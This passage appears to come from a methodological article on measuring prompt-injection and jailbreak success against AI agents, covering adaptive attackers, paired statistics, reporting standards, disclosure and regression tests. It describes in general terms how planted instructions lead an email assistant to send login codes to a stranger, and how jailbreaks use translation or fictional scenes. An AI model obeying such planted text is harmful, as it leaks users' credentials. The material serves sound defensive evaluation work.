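Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they didn't test them all on the same benchmarks. They also placed no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. The results are strong evidence against claims of near-total protection, but they don't show how much extra work a defence creates for an attacker with little computing power.

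An adaptive attacker also gets more attempts, which raises the success rate even if the revisions don't help. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that partly separate the effect of revision from that of extra attempts. The study tested planted instructions collected from real websites on seven browser agents in 1,024 tasks. Used once and unchanged, the instructions succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When language models revised the instructions after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, the success rate was 31% to 95%.

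With the original instructions, the agent built on Kimi K2 failed in 0.59% of tasks. If repeated attempts are independent, sending those instructions 64 times could have made it fail in at most about 32% of tasks, so most of the rise to 95% must have come from the revisions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a limit of 73%. The adaptive attacker achieved only 31%, so repetition alone could explain the whole increase. Chen and colleagues would have to run the unchanged instructions 64 times to settle this.

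### Replaying old attacks or searching for new ones

A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to repeat, and another team can run exactly the same attacks. But developers can train against published attacks, and attackers move on to new ones. Dziemian and colleagues therefore plan to update their benchmark with new competitions every quarter. They published only 95 of their attacks and offer to run the full set for others, which keeps the benchmark useful for longer but makes independent checks harder.

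A fresh search stays relevant because it targets the current version's weaknesses. But two searches with the same budget can find very different attacks, as Bhatt and colleagues found with different random seeds. One new search on each version therefore isn't enough to tell whether a model is safer or the attacker was unlucky.

Running both is worth the extra effort when a decision depends on the result, because together they can show what kind of change occurred.

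| Success rate of the old attacks | Success rate of repeated new searches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The new version is more resistant, at least to this kind of attacker |
| Falls | Stays the same | The update blocks known attacks but not new ones |
| Stays the same | Falls | The update may obstruct the search without fixing known weaknesses |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | There is no sign of an improvement |

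If a team can either rerun the old attacks or search for new ones, but not both, the choice depends on what it wants to show. Rerunning the old attacks is enough to check whether a particular vulnerability is still open, but new searches are needed to support a claim that a model is generally hard to attack.

### A fair comparison of two versions

Suppose the developer of the email assistant wants to know whether a new version is safer than the old one. A fair comparison could follow these steps:

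1. Write down the threat model, including every place where the attacker can put text, and report each place separately.
2. Choose the scenarios before testing either version, and use the same ones for both. If the team picks attacks because they beat the old version, the new one will look better than it is.
3. Use the same harness, tools, starting state and limits. If the two versions normally come with different harnesses, the team can test each with its own, but the result then applies to the whole product, not to the model.
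4. Give the attacker the same number of attempts, the same feedback and the same stopping rule on both versions. An adaptive attacker should start a new search for each version, and the team should repeat these searches several times.
5. Score both versions with the same success check, and inspect a sample of runs from each by hand.
6. Run both versions in the same period and in random order, so that busy servers or changed web pages affect them equally.
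7. Compare the results scenario by scenario.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that some attacks make many extra calls to other models between attempts, so two attacks with the same number of attempts can use different amounts of compute. A team should therefore also record the attacker's total compute. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the sixth step is impossible. The team then has to rely on stored results and can't rule out that something else changed in the meantime.

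The last step is called a paired analysis, and it usually gives a more precise answer from the same runs. Suppose the team runs 100 independent scenarios once on each version, with these results:

| | New version fails | New version resists |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 15 | 13 |
| Old version resists | 3 | 69 |

The attack succeeds in 28 of 100 scenarios on the old version and 18 on the new one, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the team treated the two sets of results as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 22 points, so the new version might be no safer.

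But the scenarios are the same, and some are simply easier to attack than others. The 84 scenarios in which both versions behave alike don't favour either of them. If *b* is the number of scenarios in which only the old version fails, *c* the number in which only the new one does, and *n* the total, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With *b* = 13, *c* = 3 and *n* = 100, the standard error is 3.9 points, and the interval narrows to between 2 and 18 points. McNemar's exact test uses only the 16 scenarios in which the versions differ. If neither version were safer, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2% of the time.

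With several runs per scenario, the team can subtract one version's success rate from the other's in each scenario and average the differences. If some scenarios are variants of one another, the team should treat each group of variants as one unit when it calculates the interval. Pairing removes differences in difficulty between scenarios, but it can't correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on one version.

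### Do rough rankings survive anyway?

Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which is safer, not whether an attack success rate is 20% or 30%. Some evidence suggests that flawed measurements usually still get the rough ranking right. If so, much of this care is unnecessary.

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the attack success rate against each model stayed fairly constant during the competition, and the models' ranking was broadly the same in later reruns. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of people who attacked a model and the success rate against it. The ranking is therefore unlikely to reflect the models' reputations.

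Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three models and scored the responses in three ways. The average success rates differed greatly between scoring methods, but Llama 2 was always the most resistant model, followed by Qwen3 and then Vicuna.

Even the study of tool descriptions offers some support. If an attacker can choose whichever of the two places works better against each model, only 15 of the 78 pairs of models change order compared with the ranking based on tool outputs. In the published results, 12 of those 15 pairs involve Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.4. For the other 11 models, testing only tool outputs would have given nearly the right order. But nobody could have identified the two exceptions from that test, because they looked like the safest models in it.

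Rankings are less reliable when the attacker changes. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 failed more than three times as often as Kimi K2 with the original instructions, but less than a third as often against the adaptive attacker. Seven of the 21 pairs of agents changed order, although the rates in some of those pairs were nearly equal.

A fixed test may also be too easy to show a difference between the models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that AgentDojo attacks with fixed targets succeeded 0.7% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.8% against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attacks aimed for an incorrect result close to the user's task, the rates were 3.4% and 13.7%.

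Changing the judge can also reverse the order of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge.

Rankings of attack methods seem especially sensitive to how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks, including one that translated requests into less common languages. Translation ranked first, at 96%, when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. It also ranked first with the trained classifier, but last, at 2.7%, with the language model that followed detailed criteria. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses they reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English.

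The number of attempts had a similar effect. A rewriting attack initially had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for an attack based on fictional scenes. Nguyen and colleagues then gave the fictional-scene attack five responses instead of one and reduced the rewriting attack from five searches to one. The fictional-scene attack then led by 66% to 16%. They never repeated the full experiment, so chance may account for part of the change.

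A large gap in attack success rate between two models is reasonable evidence about which one is safer against the kind of attacker tested. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can write to a different part of the agent's input or keep revising the attack. Developers checking a fix have even less reason to rely on rough rankings, because two versions of the same product may differ by only a few percentage points, and changing the judge or the number of attempts can easily produce a gap that large.

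## What a report of a finding should contain

Readers can tell whether two attack success rates are comparable only if both teams state how many attempts they made, how they defined success and where they planted the attack text. Many published tests lack such details. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), by the maintainers of Inspect Evals, names incomplete or poor documentation as one of the key obstacles to reproducing results.

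### What each kind of claim requires

A sceptical reader may want to rerun the test, rescore its stored outputs under another success rule, or reject the conclusion. The information they need depends on the claim.

| Claim | To rerun the test | To rescore the outputs | To reject the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The exact planted text, starting state, harness and model version | The trajectory and final state of the successful run | Evidence that the action never happened, or that no attacker could create the conditions |
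| Rate | All of that, plus the number of runs, the stopping rule and how the team chose the attack | Every run, including failures and interrupted runs | A new batch that differs by more than the stated margin and by more than chance would explain |
| Comparison | The same details for both systems, with the attempts allowed on each | Results for every scenario on each system, and the judge's error rates on each | A gap that disappears when both systems get the same scenarios, attempts and judge |
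| Cause | The attacked scenario and its matched control | The control runs as well as the attacked ones | Equal harm in the control, or another difference between the two scenarios that explains the result |

A report should include full records of failed runs as well as successful ones, because some attacks may have failed for reasons other than the agent resisting them. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of agent tests that found quality problems such as faulty tool use, which can be mistaken for resistance.

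### A report for the email example

Team A could sum up its finding in one line: "Prompt injection makes the email assistant leak login codes 30% of the time." A full report, with invented details, might look like this:

| Item | Team A's full report | What the one-line version leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In this scenario, the planted request makes the assistant send a login code to a stranger in about 30% of runs | Whether 30% refers to runs, users or attack texts |
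| Threat model | A stranger can send the user one email and knows which assistant the user has, but sees neither the inbox nor the assistant's replies | Whether a real attacker could do this |
| Model and version | Hosted model "example-5-2026-09-15", called through the provider's API | Whether the result applies to the model now in use |
| Dates | 9 November 2026, 14:00 to 17:00 UTC, with attack and control runs in random order | Whether the provider has changed anything since |
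| Settings | Medium effort and default sampling; the API accepts no temperature or seed | Whether users have the same settings |
| Harness | Assistant build 4.7.1, system prompt 12, at most 15 tool calls, no memory, up to three retries after a provider error | Whether the product has safeguards that the test lacked |
| Tools and mocks | A simulated mailbox that stores sent mail but lacks the real service's block on suspicious recipients | Whether the real service would have delivered the code |
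| Starting state | 12 messages with the planted one third from the top; clock fixed at 9:00; mailbox restored before every run | Whether earlier runs affected later ones |
| Success check | Code searches the sent folder for the current login code in a message to the attacker's address; a person confirmed all 40 verdicts | Whether drafts, old codes or false statements counted |
| Scenarios | One | Whether the rate holds for other inboxes |
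| Runs | 20 completed with the attack and 20 with the control, a number fixed in advance | Whether the team stopped when the count looked good |
| Attempts | One per run, always with the same text. The team had tried 12 drafts once each and chosen this one; those trials are not in the count | How many other texts failed |
| Exclusions | Two attack runs ended in provider errors before the assistant fetched any mail. The rate would be 27% if both counted as failures and 36% if both counted as successes | Whether missing runs changed the rate |
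| Counts | 6 successes in 20 runs | Whether 30% means 3 in 10 or 300 in 1,000 |
| Interval | 15% to 52% (95% Wilson interval) | How far the true rate could be from 30% |
| Control result | 0 of 20 with a harmless announcement of the same length from the same sender (one-sided Fisher's test, *p* about 0.01) | Whether the assistant sends codes anyway |
| Stored trajectories | All 42 runs with their final mailboxes; the developer has them, and others can apply for access | Whether anyone can check the scoring |
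| Interests | The developer paid for the test; team A sells no competing product | Whether the team gains from a high or low figure |

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a collection of records on how AI models are tested, treats every missing field as a claim not made. By that rule, the one-line version contains no claim that the current assistant leaks codes or that planted text causes the leak.

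The full report also makes clear a weakness in team A's finding. The simulated mailbox lacks the real service's block on recipients, so the six successes show that the assistant sends the code but not that the real service would deliver it. Team A could test this with a few runs on a test account it owns.

A report that covers several scenarios should give the counts for each, so that readers can calculate any-of-*k* rates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, recommends intervals that account for the judge's errors as well as chance.

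### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance covers much of this list, but mostly for tests of what models can do, not for attacks on agents. CAISI's guideline on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, comes closest because it also covers agent systems. CAISI released the initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's December list of CAISI publications does not include a final version.

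Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft asks evaluators to consider reporting results for each test item alongside totals, and to qualify their claims. The draft treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers object that it presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They would make repeated runs a basic requirement. Their own tests use five runs per task, which is too few for many attacks. An attack with a 30% success rate fails all five runs about 17% of the time.

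In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Two of its recommendations apply well to red teaming, although red teaming and agent tests are outside its scope. It recommends that evaluators who refine a test record each change, the reason for it and its effect. For a red team, that means keeping a log of its attack drafts. It also recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. For agent tests, it refers readers to other documents, including an example protocol from the evaluator METR and a guide to building agent benchmarks by Zhu and colleagues.

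The row on conflicts of interest comes from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's industry department (ISED). It asks evaluators to disclose these conflicts, the judge model's prompt and version, and how far people checked the automated scores. It also asks for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations.

Several other NIST documents address parts of the problem:

- NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a finished report from February 2026, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions or mix up different notions of performance.
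- In November, NIST (2026) released a draft set of shared terms for attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.
- NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a finished workshop report ("SI" stands for super intelligence), which leaves evidence collection and the sharing of incident information to future work.

Forms for reporting flaws to developers often ask for much less than team A's table contains. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had 7 to 53 fields. Most forms record only the model's name or leave further details to free text. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the user's location and the access channel, because people can reach the same model through a website, an API or another company's product.

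Longpre and colleagues propose a common report format with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It produces a machine-readable report that the sender can pass to several developers and incident databases at once. The format has a working demonstration but is not an adopted standard. The six required fields can't hold everything in team A's table, so a red team that fills in only those should attach its full report.

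Evaluation logs can supply many of the technical details automatically. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect records the task, the model, the generation settings, any errors, and the input, output and score of each sample. With several large providers, Inspect also saves an identifier for each request, including retries, so a team can ask the provider about a specific response. But by default it keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed. A red team should turn on full logging before it starts, and should also save the final mailbox, since the success check depends on it.

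Inspect also lets reviewers change a score. The log keeps the original value and can record who changed it and why. A team can safely read a log it receives from someone else, but UK AISI warns that resuming an interrupted test from a log runs code named in it, so users should do this only with logs they trust.

### Openness and misuse

Attackers can use the same details that another team needs to rerun an attack. ISED therefore distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can get more, subject to controls, and developers may need the full details to fix the problem.

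| Choice | What an outsider can verify | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The scoring, and the rate as long as the tested version is available | Attackers get a working text, and developers may train against that text alone |
| Release to the affected developer | Only what the developer chooses to confirm | The developer may play the finding down |
| Rerun by a trusted third party | That a second team obtained a published count under published conditions | Outsiders have to trust that team's competence and independence |
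| Hashed release | Nothing at first; later, that the released files are the ones the team held on the stated date | The files may still be incomplete or fabricated |
| Delayed release | Nothing until the date; then the scoring, and the rate if the old version still runs | The provider may have withdrawn the version by then |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same fingerprint. If a team publishes the hash of its archive in November and the archive itself in March, anyone can check that the team didn't alter the records in between.

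If the file contains only a short planted sentence, the team should add a long random string before hashing it, because an attacker could otherwise hash many likely sentences until one matches. A team could publish hashes of several archives and later reveal only the most flattering one. To rule this out, it can publish its test plan, including the number of runs and the success rule, before it starts, and then publish a single hash for all the results.

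Team A can combine these options. It could send everything to the developer at once, have a third party rerun the attack, publish its table and a hash but not the planted text, and release the rest after a fix. The third party should finish before the fix because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a flaw in hosted software may not be reproducible afterwards. A third party that gets the files after the fix can only rescore old runs.

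Such arrangements already exist. CAISI helped analyse the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and will receive its data, including participants' attack strategies, although the organisers published only a small fraction of the attacks.

If a report withholds the planted text, outside readers can't judge whether it resembles anything a real attacker would write. Team A's table reveals little that would help an attacker, since planted requests to forward mail are well known. But when a technique is new, an attacker could learn what to try from the threat model alone, so ISED recommends that public descriptions be too general for readers to infer the method.

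### Turning a finding into a regression test

Once a second team has confirmed a finding, the developer can keep it as a regression test and rerun it after every change to the assistant. Because the attack works only some of the time, the developer has to choose a threshold rate and a number of runs in advance. Suppose it wants evidence that team A's attack now succeeds less than 5% of the time. Under each of the following rules, an assistant with a true rate of 5% or more would pass at most 5% of the time:

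| Successes allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

A rule that allows no successes needs the fewest runs, but almost half the time it would reject a fix that had cut the rate from 30% to 1%. Allowing a few successes reduces these false alarms, though it takes more runs.

The threshold should depend on how many attempts an attacker can make. If an attacker who messages 200 users should collect less than one code on average, the success rate must be under 0.5%. Showing that takes 598 runs without a success.

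The developer could build the test in four steps:

1. Freeze the planted text, starting state, tools and success check, and give the set a version number.
2. Confirm that the test can still detect the attack, by running it on the old version or with a scripted agent that obeys the planted message. Otherwise a broken mail tool would look like a successful fix.
3. Add ordinary tasks in which the user really does want mail sent. An assistant that refuses to send anything would pass the attack test but be useless, and Stanford AIMS Lab recommends harmless requests in red-team tests for this reason.
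4. Complete the planned number of runs and count them all. If the test fails, reopen the finding.

Repeating a failed test until it passes would defeat the purpose. If the true rate is still 5%, a developer that tries the 93-run test up to ten times has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

A pass means that one text, in one inbox, probably succeeds less often than the threshold. The weakness may remain, because the developer may have blocked little more than that wording. CAISI observes that models are becoming more robust to known, fixed attacks, which makes such attacks less useful for measuring security.

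The red team can make the test harder to pass by accident by writing several variants of the attack and withholding some from the engineers working on the fix. If the original text stops working but the withheld variants still succeed, the fix is too narrow. The variants cover only attacks that one red team thought of, so even if the fix passes on all of them, the developer still needs to search for new attacks after major changes. Each successful attack can become another regression test.
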